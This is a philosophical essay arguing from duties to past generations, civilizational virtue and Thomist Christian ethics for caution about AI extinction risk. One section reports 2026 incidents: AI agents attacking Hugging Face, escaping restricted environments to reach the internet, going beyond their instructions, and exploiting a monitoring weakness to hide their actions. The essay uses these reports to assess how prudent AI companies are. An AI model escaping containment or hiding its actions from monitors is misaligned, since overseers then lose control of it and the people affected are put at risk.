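Cologne's medieval masons built for God, for the city's prestige and for pay. Most people in most centuries worked mainly for their own children and wouldn't have understood what "humanity's potential" meant. Citing them in support of efforts to reduce AI risk may therefore seem dishonest.

But an ancestor didn't have to care about humanity to have a complaint about extinction. A woman who saved for her grandchildren would have wanted her family to continue, and someone who gave land to a monastery would have wanted monks to go on praying there. Extinction would end both. The people who finished Cologne Cathedral also had partly different aims from those who began it. Prussia's Protestant king helped pay for the work, and many supporters saw the Catholic cathedral as a German national monument, which the archbishop in 1248 probably didn't intend. But finishing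 it honoured the original builders more than leaving it incomplete, with a crane still on the tower, would have.

Some of what earlier generations wanted was unjust. Cologne expelled its Jews in 1424, and the cathedral's medieval choir stalls include a carving that mocks them. Ord acknowledges in his foreword to Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021) that some past choices held humanity back. We don't owe it to persecutors or slaveholders to carry on their work. Kaczmarek and Beard can explain this because they hold that sacrifices give us moral reasons but the mere wishes of the dead don't bind us. Slaveholders took enslaved people's labour by force, so it was not a gift. We owe enslaved people an honest record and perhaps some repair, and extinction would end any chance of either.

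The effective altruist post *What We Owe the Past* uses Ord's numbers to argue that past people's views deserve weight. Past people were about as intelligent as we are, and the 7 billion people alive when Ord wrote were 7% of everyone who had ever lived. If we counted opinions like votes, the dead would have about thirteen for every one of ours, and they would probably reverse much of what we consider moral progress. It seems better to respect what past people built and the sacrifices they made than to let them outvote the living.

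### Would they have chosen caution or cures?

For most of history, around half of all children died before growing up. A mason in 1300 who had buried three of his children might have cared more about medicine than about the risks of inventing it. He might have thought that people who delayed a cure for childhood cancer were failing him.

We can only guess what most of our ancestors would have wanted. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020), Ord observes that people lived for about 195,000 years before anyone left written records. That is more than 97% of human history, though a much smaller share of all the people who have lived. We do know that Petrov and Arkhipov wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Arkhipov refused to let his submarine launch a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and an AI disaster would undo what he achieved.

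The argument allows for change. Aschenbrenner, in *Burkean Longtermism*, stresses that Burke wanted improvement as well as conservation. He takes from Burke a respect for economic growth and for institutions that correct their own mistakes, and vigilance against war, plague and tyranny. He is also sceptical of grand plans to steer the distant future. Someone who thinks this way could welcome AI in hospitals and still object to building a system that nobody could correct if it went wrong.

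The four versions can disagree about a gamble. Suppose superintelligence had a 90% chance of curing most diseases and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If respecting sacrifices meant getting as much good from them as possible on average, a person might have to accept the gamble. A trustee would more likely refuse, because someone who looks after a family's savings is allowed to invest them but not to stake them all on one bet, even at good odds.

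A duty to past generations is also much easier to reconcile with a long delay than the present-generation case is, though the delay would still harm the living. For Bostrom, a cure that arrives twenty years late is a disaster for people who die while waiting. The same cure would fulfil a medieval mason's hopes for his descendants almost as well as one that arrived on time.

### How much the living have to give up

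Kaczmarek and Beard think the strength of the duty depends on how much we can affect the worth of past people's sacrifice, how much we would have to give up, and how willing we would be to give it up anyway. They also hold that past people can't oblige us to sacrifice more than they did. That limit is high, since some of them gave their lives. Women in earlier centuries ran far greater risks in childbirth, so in the case of a freely chosen extinction, the limit wouldn't even excuse a woman from having children, and her right to refuse must have some other basis.

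A duty to the dead shouldn't usually override the urgent needs of the living. During a famine, the clergy of a cathedral ought to sell its silver to feed people, and many who donated it would have agreed, but they shouldn't demolish the building for a car park. AI safety is usually more like protecting the cathedral from fire than finishing another tower, since it preserves an entire inheritance for far less than society spends on comforts. But the duty doesn't determine how to divide a budget between AI safety and malaria. Ord gives the proceeds of his book to organisations that protect the long-term future, and donates from his own income to global health.

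The duty also requires people to guard against extinction, not just to avoid causing it. A cathedral dean who never set a fire but refused to install smoke alarms would be a bad trustee, whether a fire started by arson or lightning. Trusteeship therefore supports deflecting asteroids as well as regulating AI companies. If an asteroid struck despite everyone's best efforts, nobody would have failed their ancestors. AI developers have a more direct responsibility than most people because they might cause extinction themselves.

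Trustees can't meet their duty just by delaying a disaster until after they retire. A treaty that postponed an inevitable catastrophe from 2040 to 2160 might satisfy someone who counts only people alive now, but a trustee would object that it leaves our successors with an inheritance they can't pass on.

### Would disempowerment break the chain?

Suppose AI systems took control of human affairs but looked after Cologne Cathedral perfectly, replacing each worn stone, keeping the archives and letting people hold services there. Much of the inheritance from past generations would survive. Someone who cares only about preserving buildings, poems and music might think it was still being passed on as before.

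Earlier generations left political freedoms as well as objects. In 1288, Cologne's citizens fought their archbishop at Worringen and freed the city from his rule. People elsewhere later fought for parliaments, trade unions and votes for women. Disempowerment by AI would waste many of those sacrifices even if nobody died.

Ord told Fitch that humanity controls its own destiny and that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans, mainly because humans have greater mental abilities. People who lost control to AI would be in the chimpanzees' position. They could receive an inheritance but couldn't act as its trustees, because the AI would decide whether it survived. On the trusteeship view, it would be wrong to put our children in that position, even if the AI took good care of the inheritance.

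One could argue that machines would be humanity's new heirs, especially if they had learned from everything people wrote. A trustee of what past generations left might have to take that claim seriously if the last humans had freely chosen the machines as successors. The claim would be much weaker if the machines had killed everyone to get the inheritance. Many legal systems don't let a murderer inherit from his victim, even if he would take good care of the property.

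## Virtues of a civilization

People who let an inheritance go to ruin may wrong whoever left it to them, but most of us would also think them careless, even if nobody had a complaint. Ord makes this kind of judgement about humanity as a whole. In his 2019 talk, Ord said that by risking its entire future, humanity displays "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". His argument runs roughly like this:

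1. An agent that risks its whole future for small, short-lived gains lacks prudence, and probably patience and self-discipline too.
2. We can think of humanity as a single agent.
3. Humanity runs serious risks of destroying itself and makes little effort to reduce them.
4. So humanity lacks these virtues and has reason to acquire them.

In *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity lacks prudence when it doesn't take the risks seriously, patience when the present generation endangers all later ones for its own benefit, and self-discipline when it knows about a risk but doesn't prioritize it. He also includes hope, perseverance and responsibility among the civilizational virtues, and he thinks the way people treat animals and the environment may show a collective lack of compassion.

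Ord often compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, he told the Future of Life Institute, and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which would make it sixteen in a life of eighty years. It has just become strong enough to get itself into serious trouble. Politicians rarely plan more than two elections ahead, and Ord likens those eight years to the next eight hours of the teenager's life. (In a life of eighty years it would be nearer six.)

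The comparison resembles longtermism in assuming that humanity has a long future, but it doesn't depend on how many people will live in that future. The future needn't be very long either. If humanity had 10,000 years left instead of 800,000, planning for only eight of them would still be very short-sighted.

### Whether humanity is an agent

A teenager can decide to be more careful, but humanity has no common will, and it's unclear who would decide for it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that to count as an agent, a group needs something like beliefs about the world, something like goals, and the ability to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. It doesn't need a mind or feelings of its own, but its beliefs and goals must be reasonably consistent, which is harder for a group than it sounds.

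Suppose three directors of an AI company have agreed to pause training if a model is dangerous and a pause would help.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a pause help? | Should we pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board accepts both reasons for a pause and still votes against it. To avoid this, the directors could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. The company would then pause, although most of its directors oppose pausing. So a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, and we can't always tell whether a group is prudent by counting its prudent members.

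An AI company meets List and Pettit's conditions fairly easily. Its board can settle on a view, its business plan sets its goals, and its executives can stop a training run the same day. A working state meets them too, though less neatly, because a new government may reverse the last one's policy and one ministry may undo another's work.

Humanity as a whole doesn't meet the conditions for being a group agent. Scientists can agree on a report about AI, but no institution adopts it as humanity's view or can act on it everywhere. The conditions are even harder to meet for Ord's group agent, which includes everyone who has ever lived or will live, because the dead and the unborn can't take part in any decision. Sandberg, who is sympathetic to Ord's idea, also thinks humanity has little control over its collective actions now, because it consists of rival states with no authority above them.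 He points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs that it could gain more.

So the second premise is false if taken literally, but the argument can still be useful. Suppose a child is drowning and twenty strangers on the beach could save her by forming a chain. They aren't a group agent, but we could blame them for not becoming one. List and Pettit think it sometimes makes sense to hold a loose group responsible before it fully qualifies, because this can push its members to organise, much as parents may treat a teenager as responsible in the hope that she will become so. On this reading, calling humanity imprudent is partly a demand that people build the institutions a prudent humanity would need.

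Meeting that demand could be dangerous, because a world government might qualify as an agent and still behave terribly. Sandberg notes that a single global authority could reduce risk effectively and still be "profoundly unvirtuous", just as a totalitarian state can keep the peace for bad reasons. He also suggests that humanity may need AI to coordinate well enough to govern itself, which will worry anyone who fears disempowerment.

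Even a well-organised humanity would also differ from a teenager in who suffers from its recklessness. A teenager who ruins his health will suffer for it himself in middle age, but if people in 2026 take a gamble that goes wrong in 2150, they will have enjoyed the benefits and others will suffer the harm. We would normally call that selfish or unjust, and "imprudent" seems like the wrong word. *Towards an Adequate Environmental Virtue Ethic* (Sandler 2004) describes how philosophers extend a virtue from one area of life to another by arguing that the new case resembles the old one in every respect that makes the virtue appropriate. Prudence doesn't pass this test very well when the danger is a century away. It does much better with AI if the researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few decades are right, because many of the people taking the gamble would then be risking their own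 lives.

### Virtues of people and institutions

Ord doesn't insist on the literal reading. In a passage Sandberg quotes, he says one could treat these virtues as fundamental to morality or "simply as a useful way of diagnosing important weakness in our character". A more modest argument would drop humanity as an agent altogether:

1. People and institutions with power over a dangerous technology ought to be prudent, patient and honest about what they don't know.
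2. Many of those who build, fund and regulate AI fall short of this.
3. So they have reason to change, and the rest of us have reason to support institutions that make them change.

Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) is a good guide to this version. Vallor, a philosopher of technology, draws on Aristotle, Confucian ethics and Buddhism to describe twelve virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, courage and practical wisdom, that people need to live well with powerful new technologies. She thinks people acquire these virtues through practice and education. Because nobody can foresee where a new technology will lead, she thinks people can't rely on fixed rules or on calculating the consequences, and need good judgement instead.

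Applying the argument to individuals makes it much easier to accept, since everyone agrees that a person can be reckless. It also gives particular people something to work on. Toby Ord made a similar point in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he wanted to give his fortune away. Ord suggested treating a person's character as a number that multiplies their effect on the world. It might lie between −1 and 1 for most people, and perhaps reach 3 for a saint. If someone with a character of −0.5 gains a thousand times as much influence, they do a thousand times as much harm. The numbers are only illustrative, but the idea applies to the heads of AI companies more than to almost anyone else.

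But individual virtue isn't enough. Five AI companies with careful directors could still end up in a race that none of them wanted, if each believes that slowing down would let a less careful rival get ahead. Good institutions, however, can make a group better than its members. Sandberg's example is science, where the community can be more truthful than most scientists because rules about publishing, criticism and repeating experiments slowly remove the mistakes of individual researchers, who may be biased and stubborn.

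Philosophers disagree about when an institution itself has a virtue. Sandberg compares three accounts. Miranda Fricker thinks the institution's members must commit themselves, as members, to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. Ryan and Meghan Byerly think it is enough that the institution itself tends to behave as the virtue requires. Donald Beggs would also accept a stable pattern of good behaviour that nobody inside deserves credit for. On Beggs's account, a market that makes everyone richer could be virtuous even if its traders think only about profit. Sandberg thinks the other two accounts would exclude the market because nobody in it aims for general prosperity.

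Ord's argument therefore seems strongest when applied to companies, governments and treaty bodies, which can be agents and can have better or worse habits than the people in them. His proposals mostly concern institutions. He told Fitch that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into developing them.

### Why recklessness is a vice

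Carelessly burning the only copy of a friend's novel is reckless, but carelessly burning an old newspaper isn't, because nothing important is at stake. So it seems we have to know that something matters before we can call risking it a vice. If that is right, Ord's appeal to virtue is circular, because it assumes that humanity's survival matters and then presents our neglect of it as a further reason for concern.

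*Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill, 1983) suggests a reply, though its subject is very different. Hill describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree. He didn't like mowing and wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. It was his property, and plants have no interests for him to violate. Hill asks us to suppose that the costs and benefits to people and animals even out as well. Many of us would still be uneasy, and Hill thinks we should ask what sort of person would do such a thing rather than which right he violated. In a later paper, Hill wrote that this question calls for thinking about attitudes, understanding and sensibility, which philosophers discuss more often under virtue than in theories of rights or of costs and benefits.

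He gives other examples. A grandson flatters his grandmother for years to get her money and secretly spits on her grave when she dies. This may hurt nobody, but it shows what he is like. Of the man with the asphalt, Hill suggests that he probably lacks humility, in the sense of an ability to see things as important apart from himself and his group, and perhaps also a tendency to cherish what has enriched his life. (Christian ethics has a long tradition of thinking about humility and its opposite, pride, in which Aquinas is the central figure.)

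An executive who believes there is a 10% chance that his product will end human history might shrug and say that he has had a good life and somebody else would build it anyway. We can see that something is wrong with him before we decide whether he wrongs the living, the dead or the unborn, or whether extinction is bad for anyone at all. The appeal to virtue has the advantage that people who disagree about those questions could still agree about him. It also doesn't need any estimate of the future population.

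Hill says only that indifference to nature *often* shows that a person lacks these traits. He imagines a well-read critic who has studied biology and astronomy and still regards forests as a resource. There could be a similar critic in the case of human extinction, who has thought hard about human history, grieves over the wars and the factory farms, and would be content for the last generation to die peacefully without children. She may be wrong, but she doesn't seem shallow or arrogant, and it would be unfair to treat her view as a defect of character.

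Hill's question also doesn't completely remove the circularity. We think badly of the grandson partly because we think his grandmother deserved gratitude. If nothing about humanity deserved care or respect, the executive's shrug would be no worse than indifference to an old newspaper. Judgements about character can't make humanity's survival matter, but they can be evidence that it does, because our reaction to the executive is hard to explain otherwise.

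The circularity matters little for the most likely AI catastrophes. Nearly everyone already agrees that the deaths of 8 billion people would be terrible, so they can call it reckless to risk them without assuming what they set out to prove. The appeal to virtue is then less useful for showing that catastrophe would be bad than for understanding why intelligent people do so little about it.

### How much caution is enough

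Sandler lists among the standard complaints about virtue ethics that it describes good people but doesn't show how to act in a particular situation. For example, an official choosing between a six-month pause and a six-year pause won't get far by asking which is more prudent. Shulman and Thornley would make the same complaint about using virtue ethics to set budgets.

Other virtues may also favour building. A compassionate person thinks about the patients who will die while waiting for a cure. Courage can mean going ahead despite danger, and a society that refused every new technology because something might go wrong would look timid. Sandberg adds that a patient civilization may leave the people now living worse off, since they give up quick improvements for long-term safety. Ord recognises the danger of too much caution. He told Fitch that if institutions take to heart that they must never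 fail even once, they might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way, without anyone noticing.

Aristotle thought a courageous person avoids rashness as much as cowardice, and Vallor follows him in connecting courage with intelligent fear as well as hope. So courage isn't simply a reason to develop AI quickly. A firefighter is brave to run into a burning house to save a child, but not if he takes the neighbours' children in with him. AI developers who press ahead are a bit like a firefighter who does that, because most of the danger falls on other people. It might take more courage for an engineer to tell her employer to stop than to keep building.

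Compassion is harder to answer, because the patients are real and some of them will die. A developer with both compassion and prudence would still have to estimate how much a delay reduces the risk, and those estimates come from engineers and economists. I don't see how a list of virtues could replace Bostrom's or Jones's calculations, and Ord, who gives many numerical estimates himself, doesn't suggest it could.

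The virtues can rule out some ways of deciding. Sandler argues that we can assess a disposition by the reasons behind it, so indifference to nature is unjustified if it rests on an indefensible belief that humans are superior. Someone who dismisses AI risk because humanity has always survived so far has a similar problem, since humanity has never faced machines smarter than itself. A prudent developer would test a system before relying on it, keep the ability to turn it off, report bad results as readily as good ones, and let critics see the evidence. These virtues don't determine how long a pause should last. But people can usually recognise a careless surgeon without a formula for how careful surgeons ought to be, and stopping that surgeon is often more urgent than settling how long the operation should take.

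### The pauses of 2026

AI companies had a chance to show some of these virtues in the summer and autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources towards safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported that it was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

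In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the meantime, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions.

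An announcement of a pause is weak evidence of prudence, because a company that cared only about its image would make one too. It is more useful to look for things that a company worried about its image would have less reason to do:

- **Stopping before outsiders complain.** OpenAI announced the August pause a month after Hugging Face had made the attack public, so it could have been a response to bad press. The September pause looks better. On OpenAI's dates it began around September 20, days before newspapers covered it. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked it to embarrassing incidents from the summer.
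- **Looking for faults and publishing them.** During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. It admitted that some had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI disclosed a flaw its agents had found in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This is decent evidence of prudence, although some of it might have come out anyway.
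- **Letting others check the repairs.** On October 22, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, and training had been running again for three weeks.
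- **Accepting a real cost.** Eleven days is cheap for a company of this size. Giving up a planned release costs more, so it is probably the best single piece of evidence here. Even so, customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI might have held it back for purely commercial reasons.

OpenAI said only that its own tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so there may still be routes that take some effort. A prudent company would have said in advance what results would keep training stopped, and would have asked someone else to judge whether it had met that standard. The reports don't mention any such process.

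This evidence suggests to me that OpenAI was doing more than managing its reputation in September, but virtue is a lasting disposition, and a few weeks can't establish one. A better test will come when a competitor is ahead and nobody outside the company knows about the fault. Motives matter in practice for the same reason. On Beggs's account, a company that is careful only because it fears journalists and regulators could still count as prudent, as long as it is reliably careful. But it would have a reason to stop whenever it could keep a problem secret.

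These pauses were also decisions by individual companies. In 2020 Ord didn't recommend trying to slow technology down. He thought that if one country held back, others would run ahead and create a similar risk, and that the few people worried about the far future would only annoy everyone else by arguing against progress. He preferred to improve humanity's wisdom, including its institutions for cooperation. In 2026 a leading developer stopped training its best models twice in two months, which suggests that he was a little too pessimistic about slowing down. He may still be right about rivals, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pause on anyone else's behalf. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments agreed on a common timetable for phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, so a manufacturer that stopped making them didn't simply lose its customers to a competitor.

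## Christian ethics on human extinction and AI

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that Christians should care a great deal about preventing human extinction. He draws on the ideas of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose *Summa Theologiae* still shapes Catholic ethics, about human nature, careless killing and pride. Christian moralists traditionally use "pride" to mean trusting too much in one's own power, and Aquinas thought it the gravest of sins. Riedener's conclusion is close to the longtermist one, but he bases it mainly on what God intends for humanity.

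Riedener considers only cases in which people wipe themselves out and no other intelligent beings take their place. He asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, and leaves aside what any one person ought to do. He also sets aside the obvious wrong of killing the last people, because he wants to know whether extinction would be wrong for any further reason. He finds three:

1. God has given humanity an end to reach, and people who destroyed humanity would fail to reach any part of it.
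2. Only God has authority over life and death, so people who destroyed humanity with a technology they wrongly thought they could control would be guilty of pride.
3. Humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, so their extinction would remove the most valuable part of the physical world.

A Christian can accept some of these and reject others.

### Humanity's natural end

Aquinas believed that God governs the universe by a plan. People can't see the plan directly in this life, but they can learn something about it from the inclinations God gave them. They tend to preserve themselves, as everything that exists does, and to mate and raise their young, as other animals do. They also have an inclination that other animals lack, to know the truth, above all about God. Aquinas derived a duty to have children from the inclination to mate and raise young, but he placed this duty on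 "the multitude", so a nun doesn't break it as long as enough other people have families.

Riedener holds that humanity's failure would be total if it drove itself extinct. Everyone would fail together, people would lose every other part of their earthly purpose along with the species, and nobody could try again.

Aquinas drew much stricter conclusions from the same premises, for example that sexual acts of a kind that can't produce children are always wrong. Riedener thinks Christians can drop these conclusions. Friendship, sport and emotional life may also be part of the purpose of human life, so a person can live well without having children and without being a priest or a philosopher. He argues that any plausible version of natural law would still condemn humanity's self-destruction.

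But not every Christian has thought that the human race ought to continue. Riedener mentions Paul, who wished that everyone could be celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect who considered reproduction evil. Augustine is harder to dismiss, because Aquinas relied on him heavily. In *The Good of Marriage* (c. 401), Augustine considered the complaint that humanity would die out if everyone gave up sex. He replied that he wished everyone would, out of love and with a pure heart, because that would fill the City of God sooner and hasten the end of the world.

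Natural law gives Christians an uncertain reason to object if the last generation freely chooses a holy and childless life. But Augustine was imagining a world of saints, and his answer does not excuse building an AI that kills people who want to live.

### Pride

People can fall short of what God intends through laziness or by giving in to their appetites, but Aquinas thought pride was worse because a proud person resists God's authority. Riedener points out that in most stories of self-inflicted extinction, people lose control of something they made, so they must have overestimated their mastery of it. They would also have decided a question of life and death for the entire species.

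Riedener counts the lives that would never begin, perhaps a million billion of them, as part of that decision. This is the least secure part of the argument, because it makes the number of future people matter again and because, if preventing a life usurps God's authority, so does contraception. Riedener notes that the Catholic Church has argued against birth control in this way, although as far as he can tell Aquinas didn't. The argument doesn't need these lives, since the deaths of 8 billion people are surely enough to make the decision God's.

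Pride also explains some people's behaviour better than others'. An engineer who thinks his work has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but carries on because he is afraid of losing his job, hasn't overestimated his control over the technology. His sin might be closer to cowardice or greed. Riedener's diagnosis fits better when a company's founders believe that they can control a system nobody else has learned to control, or that only they can be trusted with it.

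### God's image, and machines that might share it

Aquinas held that humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know God, and that this capacity makes them, like the angels, God's image. Riedener compares a world of flourishing societies with a world whose only inhabitant is a lizard enjoying the sun. For a standard utilitarian, the first world contains much more of the same kind of value, while for Aquinas it contains something of a different kind, without which the universe God made would be much less perfect.

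This resembles Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself. Christians can answer critics who point to wars and factory farms by saying that people bear God's image however they behave. That answer won't persuade anyone who doesn't believe in God. Christians needn't accept Aquinas's view that everything else on Earth exists for human use. Riedener hopes they won't, and prefers to read humanity's dominion over animals as the duty of a loving guardian.

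He leaves open how to judge humanity turning itself into a non-human AI. People might miss their natural end, because the species would be gone, or they might fulfil it by perfecting their ingenuity. Changing a species so deeply might be pride, or a proper use of the powers God gave. The universe might lose its most valuable part or gain a more perfect form of reason.

Aquinas held that intellect makes a creature God's image, so having a human body can't be essential, because angels don't have one. A machine that truly understood the world and could know God might then bear God's image too. A follower of Aquinas can reply that machines process symbols without understanding them, and that God creates each rational soul directly, which no engineer can do. The objection to machine successors would then depend on a disputed claim about machine minds. Christians who base human dignity on God's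 having become human in Jesus have a firmer reason to reject a handover to machines, because their reason holds however clever machines become.

### How carelessness becomes a kind of killing

All three arguments concern how bad extinction would be. They don't yet show that people must act, and a technology company could reply that it has no intention of killing anyone.

Aquinas held that a person may defend himself even if the attacker dies, provided he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The general idea, known as the doctrine of double effect, permits people to cause a harm they foresee but don't intend, as long as the good they seek is in proportion to the harm and they have no less harmful way to achieve it.

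A good intention doesn't excuse carelessness. In the *Summa* (II-II, question 64, article 8), Aquinas argues that someone who kills by accident while doing something lawful with due care isn't guilty of homicide, but that someone who neglects due care is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". Riedener's example of such neglect is a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to avoid being late for a faculty meeting.

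Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to do something that may kill people without due care, or when a safer way would achieve nearly the same good.
2. Developing advanced AI may kill everyone.
3. Research, testing and international agreements would make it safer and would cost little of the good it promises.
4. So it is wrong to develop advanced AI without these precautions, whatever the developers intend.

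Riedener concludes that preventing extinction falls under a negative duty, a duty not to do something, and that such duties are much stricter than the duty to help. This gives him an answer to Christians who think we should put those close to us first. *Spreadsheet morality*, an opinion piece in the American Christian magazine WORLD, objects that effective altruists treat future people as a multiplier and neglect the proper order of love, which begins with God and extends through family and church to strangers. Aquinas also thought people should love those close to them more. But this order governs whom to help first. A father may feed his own children before a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's well to feed them. Riedener adds that an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is, other things being equal, as wrong as one that will kill someone next month.

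The same strictness limits what people may do to prevent a catastrophe. A Christian who follows Aquinas may not kill, lie or steal to lower the risk of extinction, whereas a utilitarian might think it a duty to kill an innocent scientist if that would lower the risk. Riedener thinks this makes little practical difference, because people can fund research or negotiate a treaty without doing any of those things.

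Aquinas's text poses a difficulty, because he also wrote that an unforeseen bad consequence doesn't make an action worse if it follows only by accident and seldom. A 10% chance of catastrophe would presumably count as seldom, and Riedener thinks Aquinas probably used "foreseen" only for consequences that people know will happen. Riedener replies that Aquinas must have been wrong, since someone who throws stones off a cliff acts wrongly even if they kill a passer-by only 5% of the time. He suggests that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, and that his followers should use it or something similar. Using expected value repairs the argument, but it also makes a tiny chance of an enormous disaster look overwhelming. A follower of Aquinas may want to say instead that due care extends to dangers a sensible person would take seriously. That would include a 10% chance of catastrophe but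 exclude a stranger's threat to 10<sup>30</sup> people by magic.

### Whether the duty binds people who build no AI

An AI company may need to spend money on safety to avoid killing people, just as a bus company may need to repair its brakes. But the duty not to kill is a negative duty, so either company could also meet it without spending anything, the bus company by leaving its buses in the depot and the AI company by stopping training its models. Riedener's argument therefore supports halting dangerous work at least as directly as it supports funding safety research.

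If a retired teacher who has never written code gives her savings to a hospital and none to AI safety, she doesn't kill anyone, carelessly or otherwise. Riedener can reply that he is talking about humanity, which does build AI and therefore owes due care. But humanity has no way of making decisions together, and the teacher can't work out her own share from a duty that belongs to everyone collectively.

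The strict duty seems to apply to some people outside the laboratories. Catholic moralists have long discussed when it is wrong to cooperate in someone else's wrongdoing, and they judge people more severely the closer and more necessary their help is. On that basis, an investor who funds a reckless training run or a government minister who licenses it without asking questions shares much of the responsibility, while a customer who uses a chatbot to check her spelling shares very little.

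Everyone else has only the ordinary duty to help. This duty can be serious. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, the priest and the Levite are plainly wrong to walk past the man by the road, even though they didn't rob him. But people may weigh this duty against other duties to help. Riedener suggests that, because a strict duty can't be traded for charity, Christians in general should put reducing existential risk ahead of disaster relief, and this goes too far. His argument is a good one against an AI company that pays for a children's hospital while it skimps on testing, but not against the teacher in Lyon.

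The ordinary duty also applies to asteroids. Riedener thinks that letting one destroy humanity would be a serious moral failure, though perhaps less grave than causing extinction ourselves.

### Would God allow it?

Christians believe in providence, God's government of the world towards its end. If God will never let humanity die out, preventing extinction seems pointless, and so does every argument for doing it, including the secular ones. (Jewish and Muslim thinkers face a similar objection and have their own replies.)

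Riedener answers the appeal to providence with an analogy to road accidents. A Christian may take comfort in believing that whatever happens on the roads fits into God's plan, but she still stops at red lights and checks her brakes as carefully as an atheist does. Trusting God doesn't mean expecting that accidents won't happen. If providence doesn't excuse careless driving, it is hard to see why it should excuse careless handling of a technology that could kill everyone.

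Riedener doesn't think the reasons for treating extinction as a special case should make anyone confident that God would prevent it. God might protect humanity because it bears his image, or because it would make little sense for Jesus to redeem a species that died out two thousand years later. After the flood, God also promises Noah that water will never again destroy all life (Genesis 9:11). But if all the suffering in history is compatible with providence, extinction may be too. The promise to Noah mentions only floods, and the Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before earth and heaven disappear, which looks more like a warning than a guarantee.

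The Catholic priest Piotr Wygnanski asks for a bigger change in how Christians think. In *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (2022), he writes that for most of history no generation could do much to shorten humanity's future, so believers could trust God with it. In his view, they have had to combine trust with responsibility since the first atomic bomb. He compares this change to one in Luke's gospel, where Jesus first sends his disciples out with no bag, bread or money, and later tells them to take a purse and a bag because their task has become harder.

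A former Catholic who replied to *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* thought that Christianity rules out human extinction. According to the creeds, Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. Paul writes of people "who are alive, who are left" on that day, and Jesus promises that the gates of Hades won't prevail against his church. So there must still be people when Christ returns, and a Christian who thinks humanity might die out first has given up a central part of the faith.

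Wygnanski's essay contains a partial answer. He follows the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and colleagues, who argue that the date of Christ's return isn't fixed and depends partly on what people do. Some early Christians thought so too, and Tertullian wrote of praying for the end to be delayed. Wygnanski argues that nobody is entitled to assume that God would end history just in time to rescue people from their own mistake. He also adapts Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent, adding that the adolescent has a vocation from God and is free to squander it.

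The critic still seems to have the plainer reading of the creeds. But even if he is right, his argument is a weaker excuse for inaction than it appears, because a promise can depend on what people do. In the Acts of the Apostles, an angel promises Paul during a storm that nobody on his ship will die. Yet when the sailors try to escape in a small boat, Paul warns the soldiers that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay.

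God's promise to preserve humanity would hold even if only a few thousand people survived. Christians in 1348 believed in the same creeds, and the Black Death still killed at least a third of Europe's population. Providence therefore rules out extinction at most. Christians still have good reason to fear the deaths of nearly everyone now alive, or a long period of rule by machines that nobody can remove.

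### Giving up some control

Roser, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, raises a subtler doubt in *Control or surrender*. He notices that effective altruists try to use every opportunity to improve the world, whereas the Bible often praises people for letting opportunities go. God tells Gideon to fight with 300 men when 32,000 are available. Jesus points to birds that store nothing and lilies that do no work. In Mark's gospel, a farmer scatters seed and it grows while he sleeps, though he doesn't know how.

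Roser suggests three reasons for this, which he calls speculative: God understands a complex universe much better than people do, people who feel responsible for everything wear themselves out, and letting go teaches trust and humility, as in the story of Gideon, who couldn't boast about a victory won with so few men. He suspects that the full reason is deeper and more mysterious. He also thinks that surrender, if Christians mean it, must sometimes change what they do, so they can't keep the attitude of trust while acting exactly as an effective altruist would.

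Riedener finds this halfway position unstable. He asks whether Christians may then check their brakes half as often as atheists do. He thinks faith in God requires either ordinary caution or none at all.

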